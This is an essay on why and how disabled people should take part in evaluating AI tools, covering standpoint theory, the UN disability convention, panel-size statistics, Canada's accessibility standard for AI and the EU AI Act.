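The idea behind it comes partly from standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed in the 1980s. They argued that what people can know depends on their place in society, and that people badly served by an arrangement often understand it better than those it suits. Adam has to know how drivers and pedestrians react to him, but they don't need to know anything about him. Most standpoint theorists add that such understanding takes effort and often comes from comparing experiences with others, so being disabled doesn't automatically make someone a good tester.

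In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes a related problem, testimonial injustice, in which listeners believe a speaker less than they should because of a prejudice. The strangers who push Adam back onto the sidewalk because they think he is confused do something similar. A tester would do it by dismissing a disabled person's report of a fault as a user mistake. The tester would then have the necessary knowledge, but it would not affect the result.

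Speech data provide some evidence that people with a disability notice things other people miss. SEP-28k is a large collection of three-second podcast clips with people who stutter. Trained annotators, who probably didn't stutter, labelled each clip for signs of stuttering. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (Tang, Li and Wu, 2026) reports that researchers who stutter later rechecked 2,621 of the clips and changed the labels of more than a quarter. They found that the annotators had often marked ordinary pauses and fillers as stuttering.

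Tang and colleagues also worked with speech therapists and people who stutter to write new labelling instructions. Participants who stutter used cues such as changes in breathing to tell different types of stuttering apart. Developers often cut such sounds out of recordings before training a speech recogniser.

The changed labels show that the two groups heard the clips differently, but the new labels may still be wrong. Even people who stutter and experienced therapists often disagree about a clip. But there is sometimes good reason to believe the speaker. A silent gap might be a moment of thought or a word that wouldn't come out, and the speaker is best placed to know which.

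The argument is weakest where it claims that disabled people have to take part themselves. In the podcast, Treviranus says that she tested the models with a "capture" of her friend, which suggests a recording. The friend supplied the case, perhaps without being there, and an expert who knew her well did the testing. The story is therefore good evidence that testers need to know about people like her, but weaker evidence that she needed to be present. However, it is a matter of luck whether an expert knows someone like her. The developers apparently had no one who knew of such a case, and Treviranus could only pass on what she had already seen.

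### The slogan and the UN convention

The demand for a share in decisions is older than the disability movement. In 1505, the Polish law *Nihil novi* barred the king from making new laws without parliament's consent, and a Latin version of "nothing about us without us" became associated with it. Charlton (1998), in *Nothing About Us Without Us*, writes that he learned the English slogan in 1993 from William Rowland and Michael Masutha, the leaders of Disabled People South Africa, who had both heard it from someone from Eastern Europe at an international disability rights conference.

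Charlton, a disabled American activist, interviewed more than fifty disability rights activists in ten countries. One of them, Joshua Malinga from Zimbabwe, described an international rehabilitation conference in Winnipeg around 1980, where 200 of the 5,000 delegates were disabled. The disabled delegates demanded half the seats on the organisation's executive committee. They lost the vote by a wide margin and, with some others, formed their own organisation, Disabled Peoples' International.

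Disability rights activists wanted control, not just to be heard. Charlton calls this demand for control the essential theme of the movement. He also appeals to what disabled people know, writing that their experience is pivotal in decisions about their lives.

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the General Assembly adopted in 2006, turned part of this demand into law. Under Article 4(3), governments must "closely consult with and actively involve" disabled people, through their representative organisations, in decisions that concern them. The committee of experts that monitors the convention explained in 2018 what it thinks this requires. The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 7* (2018) sets out these points, among others:

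- Consultation starts early, before the authorities approve a law or policy.
- It covers general measures that affect disabled people indirectly. If the authorities think that a measure won't affect disabled people disproportionately, they have to prove it.
- The authorities give priority to the views of disabled people's organisations on issues that directly affect them, and explain afterwards how they considered these views.
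- A tight budget is no excuse for leaving disabled people out.

Disabled people must lead and govern these organisations. The Committee distinguishes them from organisations "for" disabled people, such as service providers, whose interests may conflict with those of the people they serve.

On this reading, a transport ministry that writes rules for self-driving cars has to consult disabled people's organisations. The duty falls on governments, so a carmaker that tests its own software has no direct obligation under Article 4(3), although national law could create one. General comments guide how a treaty is interpreted, but they are not binding in the way the treaty is.

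### The argument from justice

The moral argument doesn't depend on the treaty:

1. People who bear the effects of a decision should have a share in making it.
2. Evaluations lead to decisions, such as whether to release or buy a tool, and disabled people bear the effects.
3. So disabled people should have a share in evaluation.

The claim that people should have a say in whatever affects them is too broad. A new bakery affects the bakery next door, but few people think the existing bakery should have a say in whether the new one opens. The principle is more convincing when the effects are serious and people can't easily avoid them. By this standard, the wheelchair user has a stronger claim than the buyer of a can app, who can delete it, because she has to cross the road whether or not she trusts the cars. She also isn't the carmaker's customer, so a test involving only its customers would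 leave her out.

Some parts of an evaluation also shouldn't be decided jointly, such as whether the car detected the wheelchair, which is a question of fact. But someone has to choose which crossings to test, how many failures are acceptable, and whether an unnecessary stop counts as a fault. These choices divide risk between passengers and pedestrians, so the people at risk have a claim to a say in them.

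Testers may also measure a tool against a goal that the people concerned don't have. *Cripping AI* (2026) criticises systems that correct stuttered speech or train autistic people to behave in typical ways, because such systems treat a nondisabled standard as the goal. A test of how well a system turns stuttered speech into fluent speech can't show whether the speaker wanted this. The paper also objects that AI accessibility work often treats disabled people as people to be protected, when they could be co-creators.

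### Do tools get better when disabled people take part?

The third argument depends on evidence:

1. Tools improve more when disabled people take part in evaluating them.
2. Developers should use the methods that produce better tools, unless the costs are too high.
3. So developers should involve disabled people in evaluation.

To test directly whether tools improve more when disabled people help evaluate them, researchers would randomly assign similar teams to evaluate with or without disabled participants, then have other disabled people try the finished tools. Such experiments are hard to find. Most of the evidence comes from projects in which disabled people contributed and the results improved, with no similar project for comparison.

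One of the best examples is Apple's *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023), which began with a survey of people who stutter. They complained that voice assistants cut them off or misunderstood them and that dictation mangled repeated words. The researchers then changed the parts of the speech recogniser that caused these problems, which more than halved its error rate. Engineers might have found the same faults by listening to the recordings, but recordings couldn't have shown another of the survey's findings, that some people who stutter would avoid speech technology even if it understood them, because of the physical effort of speaking and for social reasons.

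Gong, Xue and colleagues (2024) reported in *AS-70* that leading speech recognisers improved significantly after further training on Mandarin recordings of people who stutter. But according to Tang and colleagues, annotators who don't stutter labelled the recordings, and only one of the people who checked the labels stutters. The improvement is therefore evidence for including the voices of people who stutter in the data, but not for giving them a role as judges.

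The workshops by Johnson and colleagues come closer to evaluation. In them, blind and low-vision people supplied more suitable criteria for pictures of a braille notetaker than GPT-4o did. This is direct evidence that their participation improves the test, but only indirect evidence that it improves the product.

*Co-Designing Interactions between Pedestrians in Wheelchairs and Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) is a study of the problem of crossing the road. One of the researchers, who uses a powered wheelchair, spent five weeks helping to develop signals that could appear on the car, the wheelchair or the street. The resulting design ideas aren't evidence that crossings became safer.

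Research on ordinary software offers some support for involving users. In 2015, Muneera Bano and Didar Zowghi reviewed 87 studies of user involvement in software development. Most reported a positive effect on the system's success, but some found a negative or unclear one. Many such studies ask people for their impressions of a project, and teams that involve users may also be better run in other ways.

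The Committee argues that participation yields better outcomes but offers no measurements. In the podcast, Treviranus says that economic modelling and long-term evaluations show that designing for the full range of needs costs less over time, but she gives no figures. The argument from results has plausible indirect support but very little direct evidence. Unlike the argument from justice, it would become weaker if AI judges learned to predict disabled people's verdicts well, as they already do for some descriptions of lectures.

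Products that nobody needed give the clearest support for the argument from results. In 2019, Liz Jackson, a disabled writer on design, coined the term "disability dongle" for an elegant, well-meant and useless solution to a problem that disabled people didn't know they had. A common example is a glove that turns signing into speech but doesn't help the signer understand the reply. The same criticism could apply to a beacon that wheelchair users had to carry so that cars would notice them, because it would make pedestrians responsible for a car's failure to notice them.

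Testing the glove for accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, but asking Deaf people beforehand probably would. Calling a product a "disability dongle" is also unjustified if the critic hasn't asked its intended users, since some wheelchair users, for example, might want a beacon.

Many disabled people think that involving them would make AI products more accessible. *Disabled people urge role in AI design to improve access* (Tarre, 2026) reports a UK poll of 1,032 disabled adults, in which 40% chose designing, developing and testing AI products with disabled people as a key way to improve accessibility. The polling company Opinium ran the poll for Business Disability Forum, a membership organisation for employers. According to the trade magazine THIIS, the other leading answers were easier interfaces (38%), more information about how AI can help (37%) and more support with getting started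 (36%). In a wider poll of 2,000 UK adults, 34% chose involving disabled people.

Tarre's article presents involvement as the most important step, but a sample of this size has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the top answers are practically tied. The poll's sponsor also campaigns for involvement. Because the involvement option combined design, development and testing, the poll can't show how many people care about testing itself. The poll supports the argument from justice, since it is evidence of what disabled people want, but it doesn't show whether involving them works.

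### Objections and replies

One common objection is that no small group can speak for all disabled people. Even people with the "same" disability have significantly different lives, depending on factors such as race, class and gender (AI Now Institute, 2019). The Committee accepts a version of this objection, saying that umbrella organisations can't represent individuals because they often know too little about them. Charlton admits that his own book has too little on deaf people and on people with mental and cognitive disabilities, whom he calls the largest group.

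The strength of this objection depends on what the group is for. Most wheelchair users move forwards, but the friend who moves backwards is enough to show that a car can't assume a wheelchair will go the way it faces. A small panel can prove that a problem exists, but not how common it is or that there are no others. The objection is therefore strong against a company that declares a product safe because ten disabled people liked it, but weak against asking those ten people to find faults.

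Disabled people also disagree with one another, and not only about patronising remarks or the length of image descriptions. The American Foundation for the Blind found that experts disagreed deeply about the benefits and costs of self-driving cars for disabled people. A blind person who can't drive may want the cars as soon as possible, while a wheelchair user may want them kept off the road until they can recognise her. A more cautious car would be safer for her but slower for its disabled passengers.

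Including disabled people in evaluation won't remove this conflict. Without them it would still exist, and someone on the development team would settle it, perhaps without noticing it. Kim and colleagues, who built DisaBench, suggest distinguishing outputs that a system should never produce from those whose acceptability depends on context and community norms. A car driving into a pedestrian clearly belongs in the first group. Reasonable people differ on how long it should wait for someone who has stopped at the kerb, and testers can report the range of views.

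Another objection is that users can be wrong about accuracy. Blind participants in the study by Hong and Kacorri noticed only about half of an app's mistakes, and a pedestrian can't see what a car's software has detected. This is a good reason not to measure accuracy by people's impressions, but it doesn't rule out other roles. In Treviranus's test, her friend's way of moving provided the case and the models' choices showed the failure, so the result didn't depend on the friend's opinion of the software.

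Experts may find more faults per hour than disabled testers. In 2005, Jennifer Mankoff and colleagues compared several ways of finding barriers on web pages with a laboratory study of blind users. The most consistent method was to have several web developers check the pages with a screen reader, which found about half of the known problems. Remote testing by blind people was one of the least effective methods.

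A team with a small budget should take this seriously, although the poor result came from only one way of involving blind people, in which no researcher watched them. Counting faults per hour also favours the faults that experts know to look for. A reviewer working through a list of ordinary crossings might find twenty problems in a day without ever testing a wheelchair that moves backwards. Experts are cheaper for finding common faults, but disabled users are more useful for finding problems the list leaves out.

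Participation also takes time and money. AI product staff told Moharana and colleagues that involving disabled participants, where a project hadn't already included them, brought extra costs and needed room in the schedule. This is a fair objection to running a panel for every small update, but it is less convincing when a company has money for many other tests. If participation is a matter of justice, cost can limit how disabled people take part, but it is a poor reason for never asking them.

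The risk to privacy is harder to answer, because taking part can reveal health information. Treviranus points out in *We Count* that removing names doesn't protect people with very unusual needs. A file that mentions a man who crosses the road backwards in a wheelchair would identify Adam to anyone in his neighbourhood. So the people whose cases are most useful to testers are often the easiest to recognise. Testers can avoid collecting a diagnosis when they only need to know how someone moves, but some risk remains. They should explain it honestly and let participants decide whether to accept it.

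Finally, a token consultation can make a poor product look good. A company might invite a few disabled people, ignore what they say and advertise that it worked with the community. If buyers then trust the product more, the consultation could do more harm than having none. Good intentions don't remove the problem. Kim and colleagues, who worked at a company that develops AI, admit they may have had a motive, "conscious or not", to define harms in ways the company could manage.

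Treviranus's story shows a milder version, in which the developers listened to her but then chose a remedy that fitted their usual way of working, and it failed. The Committee says that authorities must not consult as a mere formality and should reflect the results in their decisions. Disabled people can also refuse to take part or to let a company use their names. The objection is a strong reason to give participants real influence, and sometimes a reason for them to stay away. It does not justify a company testing without them, since the product would be just as poor.

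### Being consulted, judging and holding a veto

People mean different things by "taking part". Someone who is consulted gives information or advice, and others decide what to do with it. A judge's verdict counts towards the result. Someone with a veto can stop a decision alone. The arguments don't support these roles equally:

| Role | What it means at the crossing | Knowledge | Justice | Results |
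|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted | She explains how she moves, and the developers decide what to test | Strong support | Not enough if her advice can change nothing | Some indirect evidence |
| Judge | Her verdict on whether she could cross without fear counts towards the result | Strong support for what she experiences, weak for what the car detects | Strong support, especially for deciding how safe is safe enough | A little indirect evidence |
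| Veto | The car stays off the road while she or her organisation objects | Weak support | Support in a few cases | Almost no evidence |

Disabled people's knowledge doesn't by itself justify giving them a veto. An engineer may know more about the brakes than anyone else, but that doesn't mean she alone should decide whether the car goes on sale. Still, Fricker's work indirectly supports giving disabled people more than a consulting role. If developers tend to discount what they say, a formal vote makes that harder.

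The argument from justice supports a share in the decision, but others have claims too, including disabled passengers waiting for the car. The case for a veto is strongest when a harm is severe, falls mainly on one group and is hard for them to avoid, and when blocking the decision does little harm to others. Disabled contributors to DisaBench had an effective veto over which harms went on its list. Leaving a harm off the list does little damage compared with keeping a car off the road, although people who experience that harm might disagree.

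A veto also makes the problem of representation worse. If one panel member gives advice that suits only her, developers can weigh it against other advice, but with a veto she can block something that many other disabled people want. An organisation that answers to its members has a better claim to such power than an individual, but its claim still depends on who belongs to it. UN Geneva (2018) reports that at a public consultation that year, one organisation regretted that autistic people had had no part in drafting a text on disability rights, and said that some of the text's articles went against autistic people's interest.

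Rosangela Berman Bieler, a Brazilian activist whom Charlton interviewed, once thought that only disabled people should vote at the movement's meetings. She later believed that disabled people should lead, but that nondisabled people also had a role.

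## How can disabled people be involved so that the results hold up?

A company can count disabled people's judgments as part of the result and still learn little, for example if it tests tasks nobody needs or recruits ten people who all use the same screen reader. Such mistakes can happen at every stage of an evaluation, and someone has already tried a remedy for most of them.

### Choosing the tasks

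Developers tend to test the tasks they built a product for, so the makers of the can app may never learn that someone mainly wants expiry dates. A diary study like the one by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues avoids this because participants choose the tasks. But everyone does something different, so it is hard to compare two apps, and the researchers may not know the right answers. A team could use a diary to learn which tasks matter and then build a fixed test from them.

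A team with time to test only a few tasks has to choose which ones. The *Accessibility research Frequently Asked Questions* from Fable, a company that sells access to panels of disabled testers, rates a task as high-impact if people have no other way to get the service, can't do any part of a critical task on their own, or will do the task often.

Teams should fix obvious barriers before they invite users. Otherwise, ten blind testers may all get stuck at an unnamed send button and never reach the caption. W3C notes that a session to find barriers differs from an ordinary usability test in that participants usually think aloud, the facilitator talks with them a lot, and the team studies errors rather than speed or satisfaction. Timings from such a session are therefore a poor guide to how long the task normally takes. Thinking aloud is awkward while listening to a screen reader, so the facilitator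 may have to save some questions until the task is over.

### Recruiting

Companies often screen volunteers with questions about their experience. Fable gives the example of a bank that wants to test its investment site and accepts only people who already manage investments online. If the site is inaccessible, many disabled people won't have that experience, and the bank will exclude the people it most needs to hear from. The bank could instead ask volunteers whether they would like to invest online.

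How much experience testers should have with assistive technology depends on the product. W3C suggests advanced users for a tool that a company's accountants will use, and novices for a public website where people apply for disability benefits. Fable reports that 67% of its testers have used their assistive technology for more than ten years. Such testers would suit the accounting tool, but they could easily miss what confuses someone who recently lost their sight.

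Fable warns against relying on disabled employees as testers because they already know the product, have other work to do, and may soften their criticism of colleagues. Fable would profit if companies hired its testers instead, but the objections are reasonable. Employees can still catch faults early, as long as nobody presents their approval as the result of a user test.

Recruiting takes less time than companies may fear. Companies that did their own recruiting spent an average of 1.15 hours of staff time per participant, according to a report by the Nielsen Norman Group, a usability consultancy, quoted by Fable. At that rate, recruiting 20 people would take 23 hours. But the figure is for user research in general, and finding people with a rare combination of needs can take much longer.

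### How many people are enough?

W3C warns against generalising from a couple of disabled people, while Fable says that five to ten well-chosen testers can be enough to identify critical barriers. Both can be right, as some arithmetic shows.

Suppose a barrier stops a share p of disabled users, and a tester picks n of them at random. The chance that at least one person in the panel runs into it is:

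chance of finding the barrier = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a barrier stops 5% of users, a panel of five randomly chosen users has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of including at least one person it stops. A panel of 20 has a 64% chance.

The same reasoning applies when nobody fails. If the true failure rate is f, the chance that ten people all succeed is (1 − f)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when f is about 26%. So if ten people try the can app and all succeed, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 26%.

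| People in a random panel | Chance of finding a barrier that stops 5% of users | Highest failure rate still plausible if nobody fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 26% |
| 20 | 64% | 14% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |

Real panels are rarely random, since people who volunteer to test AI apps are probably more confident with them than most. The true failure rate could therefore be even higher than the figures in the last column.

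Few teams will recruit 59 people for every test, but a smaller panel can find more faults if its members are chosen deliberately rather than at random. Suppose 10% of disabled customers magnify the screen, and a fault in the app stops half of them. The fault stops 5% of disabled customers, so a random panel of ten has a 40% chance of finding it. If the tester includes three people who use magnification in the ten, the chance rises to at least 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

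This is the main reason to recruit by type of need. For the can app, the panel might include people who listen to a screen reader, read braille, magnify the screen, have a tremor, or find long answers hard to follow. Recruiting this way helps only with barriers that are concentrated in a group the tester thought of, so a barrier that affects 5% of every group is as hard to find as before.

Fable goes further and argues that assistive technology affects the experience more than the disability does, since three blind people using three different screen readers may have different experiences. That is plausible for buttons and menus, but what a person wants to know about a can doesn't depend much on their screen reader. Many people with intellectual disabilities also use no assistive technology at all, so a panel selected only by which assistive technology people use could leave them out again.

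It also helps to spread testers over time. W3C says that informal evaluations throughout development are more effective than a single formal test at the end. Four rounds with five new people each have the same 64% chance of finding the 5% barrier as one round with 20, and the team can fix problems between rounds. If the same five people come back each time, the chance stays close to 23%, because a barrier that doesn't affect them in the first round probably won't affect them later.

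### Letting each person compare tools

If everyone on a small panel uses both of two tools, the panel can often show which is better, even if it can't show how often either one fails. Disabled people differ so much from each other that comparing separate groups can mislead. In the recordings by Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues, one blind or low-vision person needed more than ten times as many actions as another to format a document. If those two had used different programs, the difference between them could have been mistaken for a difference between the programs.

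Suppose ten blind people each identify similar cans with app A and app B, and nine of them are faster with A. If the apps were equally good, a split at least that uneven in either direction would happen only about 2% of the time. For an eight-to-two split, that chance would be about 11%, so the result would be weak evidence of a difference. Half of the participants should start with each app, because people get better with practice. The second app should be tested with different cans, because participants may remember the first set.

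Asking the same people for many judgements doesn't replace asking more people. The four blind or low-vision listeners in the lecture study by Psychias and Gao made 400 judgements each. They agreed 70.4% of the time when the researchers had built the two descriptions to differ in one rule, but only 52.8% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, when the descriptions came from two different AI models. More judgements from these four people would measure their preferences more precisely, but wouldn't show what other listeners prefer.

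### A test that disabled people can take

The test itself can be inaccessible. A rating form may require people to drag a slider, or show two answers side by side in a layout that a screen reader mixes up. Blind participants then give worse ratings, or none, for reasons unrelated to the product. Offering several ways to answer, as the American Foundation for the Blind did in its survey, reduces this problem.

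Psychias and Gao built their audio rating tool for screen readers from the start, with help from a university's office for equality and inclusion. Listeners heard the lecture context along with each pair of descriptions and gave a short reason for each choice. The order was random, and listeners didn't know where each description came from. The same synthetic voice read everything, so a clearer voice couldn't make one description seem better.

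The tool ran offline on each listener's own device. People could work with their usual settings, stop by closing the program, and send back a file of answers. The researchers recorded no sound or video of them, but they also could not see where someone hesitated or misunderstood the task. A team that wants to find barriers would probably need to watch at least some sessions. When people use their own devices, the team should also record the browser, the assistive technology and the version of each, since a fault may appear in only one combination.

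Disabled employees who run evaluations also need accessible tools. Canada's standard on AI and disability, *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Accessibility Standards Canada, December 2025), requires the tools an organisation uses to assess and monitor AI to be accessible. A company that hires a blind tester but keeps the test results in an inaccessible dashboard would not meet the standard.

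### Paying people

Researchers and companies often ask disabled people to test products without pay. The four listeners in the lecture study were unpaid volunteers. If each pair took a minute, each listener gave almost seven hours. At the $30 an hour that Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues paid, the panel would have cost about $800, which is little compared with the cost of training and testing dozens of models. Unpaid tests also favour people who have time and money to spare, which can affect the results.

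The Canadian standard requires organisations to pay disabled testers fairly. Fable argues that people who are paid properly take the work more seriously. Fable has an interest in making this argument, but a company that pays the consultant who writes the report should arguably also pay the people whose experience the report describes.

Paying disabled people to take part can reduce their benefits. In the United States, for example, Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for disabled people with little money, falls by about $1 for every $2 a person earns above a small monthly amount. Test organizers should therefore tell participants in advance how and when they will be paid, and let them choose a different arrangement where the law allows it. They should also pay participants who stop early, since people who give up on a product have often found its worst barrier.

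### Scoring

A scoring system can make room for disagreements between participants. Psychias and Gao propose to sort the rules for a good description into three kinds:

- Requirements that every description has to meet. Their candidate is that a description names the thing the lecturer points at, because the listeners and the rules agreed on this.
- Professional defaults that can change, such as wording and conciseness.
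- Settings for each user, such as length and how much repetition to allow, because the listeners wanted something different from what the rules prescribed.

They present this as a hypothesis, since it comes from four people. It would be easy to apply to the can app. Every caption should get the contents right, most could begin with the product name, and each user could choose how much detail follows. If the tester averaged people's preferred lengths instead, they might get a medium length that nobody asked for.

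Disabled people can also influence the rules before anyone applies them. In the lecture study, a blind or low-vision specialist in digital accessibility reviewed 13 of the 45 rules before the researchers used them to score or train any model. The 13 rules are a small part of the standard, but this kind of review takes little effort and can prevent a team from scoring hundreds of answers against a rule that makes no sense to users.

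### Reporting each group separately

A disaggregated result is one that a tester reports separately for each group of users. Suppose 40 people try two AI meeting assistants, and these numbers of them manage to set up a meeting:

| Group | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 blind people | 19 | 15 |
| 10 deaf people | 9 | 7 |
| 10 people with speech disabilities | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 30 of 40 (75%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |

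The totals are the same, but B is clearly the better choice for a buyer who employs someone with a speech disability. The total for A also depends on whom the tester recruited. With 30 blind people and five in each of the other groups, the same success rates would have given A about 85%. A panel recruited by type of need deliberately overrepresents people with rare needs, so its overall average doesn't describe any real population.

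Success rates from small groups are imprecise. If two of ten people succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 3% and 56%. The tester should report "2 of 10" instead of "20%", which looks more exact than it is, and describe what stopped the other eight. These descriptions are often more useful to a developer than the rate.

W3C advises testers to state a study's scope, its methods and the characteristics of its participants. If all the participants were blind, the report should say that the results don't apply to all disabled people and that the study didn't check conformance to WCAG. Participants should also be able to read the results. Accessibility Standards Canada's *Summary of Standard CAN-ASC-6.2:2025* (2025) is a plain-language version of the Canadian standard, and there are also summaries in two sign languages.

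Detailed reporting conflicts with privacy. The Canadian standard requires separate results for disabled people, but it also requires organisations to make sure that nobody in their data can be re-identified. If a panel has only one deafblind tester, a row labelled "deafblind" would show colleagues or friends how that person did. The organisation could leave out the row and publish only the fault, such as "the answer does not appear on a braille display", or ask the person whether they mind the row being published.

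### Seven researchers test AI on themselves

Most studies keep the people who plan a test separate from the people who take it. In an early study of generative AI, *An Autoethnographic Case Study of Generative Artificial Intelligence's Utility for Accessibility*, Glazko, Yamagami and colleagues (2023) both planned the tests and took them. The seven accessibility researchers, all at the University of Washington, included nondisabled people and people who are blind, hard of hearing, neurodivergent or chronically ill.

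From March to early June 2023, they looked for chances to use tools such as GPT-4, GitHub Copilot and the image generator Midjourney for real needs of their own. Each person wrote down why they had used a tool, what went well or badly, whether it met the need, and whether the result was ableist. They met every week to discuss their experiences. At the end, a second researcher sorted each person's notes by theme. The team then presented the results as seven short stories about invented characters, some of whom combine two people's experiences to protect their privacy.

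"Mia" has brain fog, which makes it hard to read long texts, and used ChatPDF to summarise research papers. It often gave wrong answers. In one case it misrepresented a paper's argument as advice to consult caregivers instead of chronically ill people. Mia noticed only because they knew the paper well. AI was more useful for formatting references, although it made mistakes there too. Jennifer Mankoff, the study's senior researcher, explains in the University of Washington (2023) account that checking a reference took less mental effort than creating one.

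"Jay", a blind software developer, asked GPT-4 to describe the layout of a stock-trading app and write code for a similar one. The code looked right to him, but he couldn't check the layout. When he made a graph with GitHub Copilot's help, a colleague told him the graph made no sense.

Later tests can use a distinction that Glazko and colleagues draw from such cases. AI helped most when the user could easily check the result or when little depended on it, and least when checking required the same ability that the user had turned to AI to replace. The researchers suggest giving people a second way to check, such as by occasionally making a touchable version of a screen layout.

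The story of "Sam", who is autistic, shows why a test needs more than one judge. Sam had GPT-4 rewrite anxious work messages to sound more confident. The writing program Grammarly rated the new versions as clearer, but colleagues Sam trusted often preferred the originals and called the new ones "robotic". Sam still preferred the rewritten messages and felt relieved to have help. A tester who relied on only one of the three would have missed this disagreement.

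The design also revealed that tools could state accessibility rules without applying them reliably. GPT-4 could list the rules for accessible slides but missed several violations of them in a real set. When asked for a chart that colour-blind people could read, it used yellow, amber and green. The researcher judged that chart with an online simulator, so even this team sometimes used a substitute for disabled people's own judgement.

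The study gives no success rates, and its tools are long out of date. All seven participants were accessibility researchers, who probably write better instructions and notice more faults than most people. Its method is still valuable because people with real needs chose the tasks, used the tools for months and decided what counted as success, and could describe harms that no existing score measured.

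### What Canada's standard requires

The Canadian standard, CAN-ASC-6.2:2025, turns several of these practices into requirements. Jutta Treviranus chaired the committee that wrote it, and it shares her concern about systems built around averages. These are the clauses that matter most for evaluation:

- Clause 10.1: Disabled people must be able to take part in every role in the life of an AI system, including evaluation.
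- Clause 10.2.3: An organisation that considers AI as an accommodation must evaluate possible inequities together with the person who would use it. The example is an AI sign language interpreter, which a Deaf person must be free to refuse in favour of a human.
- Clauses 11.1.2 and 11.1.3: Organisations must check and tune their systems so that they perform comparably for disabled people and others, and report separate results for disabled people.
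- Clauses 12.5.2 and 12.6.3: Before an organisation uses a system that affects disabled people, disabled people or their organisations must test its accessibility and be fairly paid.
- Clause 12.8.3: Organisations must set the limits for unacceptable risk and harm together with national disability organisations and accessibility experts.
- Clause 12.13.3: If a system no longer meets the accessibility or equity criteria, the organisation must stop using it until it has fixed the problem.

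Clause 12.8.3 goes further than asking for feedback by giving disability organisations a part in deciding what counts as a pass. For Treviranus's self-driving cars, this would mean discussing with those organisations, before the test starts, how many missed wheelchairs should count as a failure.

The standard contains few numbers. According to its introduction, precise, testable specifications make compliance easier, but disabled people's needs and the ways they use AI vary and keep changing, so "technical precision would not address this diversity" and couldn't keep up with AI. The standard therefore concentrates on processes and intended outcomes, with more precise guidance to follow. It does require systems to meet at least the relevant parts of EN 301 549, the European technical standard.

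This flexibility means an organisation can meet some clauses too easily. The standard sets no minimum number of testers and doesn't define "comparably". If an app fails for 2% of other users, and ten disabled people try it without a failure, the company might report comparable performance, although the failure rate for disabled people could still be 26%.

Under another clause, which works well with small panels, an organisation may not postpone protection against a threat of serious or irreversible harm because it lacks measurable certainty. If one tester gets the wrong medicine dose, the company can't wait until it knows how common the error is.

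The standard is voluntary, and Accessibility Standards Canada has no power to enforce it. The organization can recommend its standards to the minister responsible for the Accessible Canada Act, and laws or contracts can make them binding. Buyers can already use the standard, for example by asking a supplier to show who tested a system and what the testers were paid. At least 30% of the experts on the organization's committees are disabled. The committee for this standard also includes an employee of Fable, which sells the kind of testing that the standard requires.

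### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, is binding but requires much less participation. The European Commission's proposal for the Act contained no mandatory accessibility requirements. In *Ensure accessibility requirements for all AI* (2022), the European Disability Forum objected that the proposal left accessibility to voluntary codes of conduct for systems that were not high-risk.

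The final law goes further for high-risk systems. These include AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, exams and access to public benefits, and AI built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices. *Article 16* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires providers to make these systems comply with two existing directives, the Web Accessibility Directive for public websites and apps and the European Accessibility Act for certain products and services. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *EU AI Act* that this duty has received far less attention than the Act's rules on risk and data.

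Companies have been given more time to comply. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, changed the timetable, and European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, sets out the new dates:

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Most of the Act | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

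One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows such a standard can presume that it meets the corresponding parts of the Act. Standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared.

Software that watches students through a camera during an exam is high-risk under Annex III, so from December 2027 a blind student should be able to operate it. But it might also treat her eye movements as a sign of cheating, and testing whether she can start the exam won't reveal that. The Act has general rules on accuracy and representative data, and it requires instructions for use to describe a system's performance for particular groups "when appropriate". None of these rules requires the provider to test the software with blind students. The Canadian standard uses the same example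 and requires that a blind student be able to choose a human supervisor instead.

The Act also requires some organisations that use high-risk AI to assess its effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using it. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 27 AI Act Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, this applies mainly to public bodies and private providers of public services, and the assessment must name the groups the system is likely to affect. A public university with exam software would have to consider disabled students, but it wouldn't have to consult them. *Recital 96* on the European Commission's site, an explanatory passage that accompanies the law, says only that organisations "could involve" representatives of affected groups.

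For other AI systems, participation remains voluntary. The can app is probably one of these systems, because describing groceries isn't on the high-risk list. Article 95 of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) provides for codes of conduct that can cover the participation of affected people and accessibility for disabled people. Recital 80 sets out a broader principle, referring to the duties of the EU and its members under the UN disability convention and saying that universal design should give everyone equal access to new technologies. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, considers it crucial to include disabled people in assessing AI, but its opinions aren't binding.

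### Testing with disabled people in model documentation

Developers usually publish a document describing how they tested each major AI model, and at least one of these documents reports testing with disabled people. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4V, an early model that accepted images, describes a trial with Be My Eyes, whose app Be My AI used the model. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people took part between March and August 2023, and by September the group had grown to 16,000. They reported that the model confidently made errors, such as listing a dish that wasn't on the menu. Be My Eyes also warns in the card against relying on the app to read prescriptions, check for allergens or cross the street.

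This is better than a general promise to consider accessibility, since the testers were real users with their own photos and the card describes what went wrong. But the card gives no error rates for their photos and doesn't separate blind testers from those with low vision. OpenAI reported that errors became rarer during the trial but gave no figures to check this against. One card from 2023 also can't show that the practice is common. To follow the Canadian clause on separate results, OpenAI would have had to publish the model's error rate for blind and low-vision users next to the rate for everyone else.
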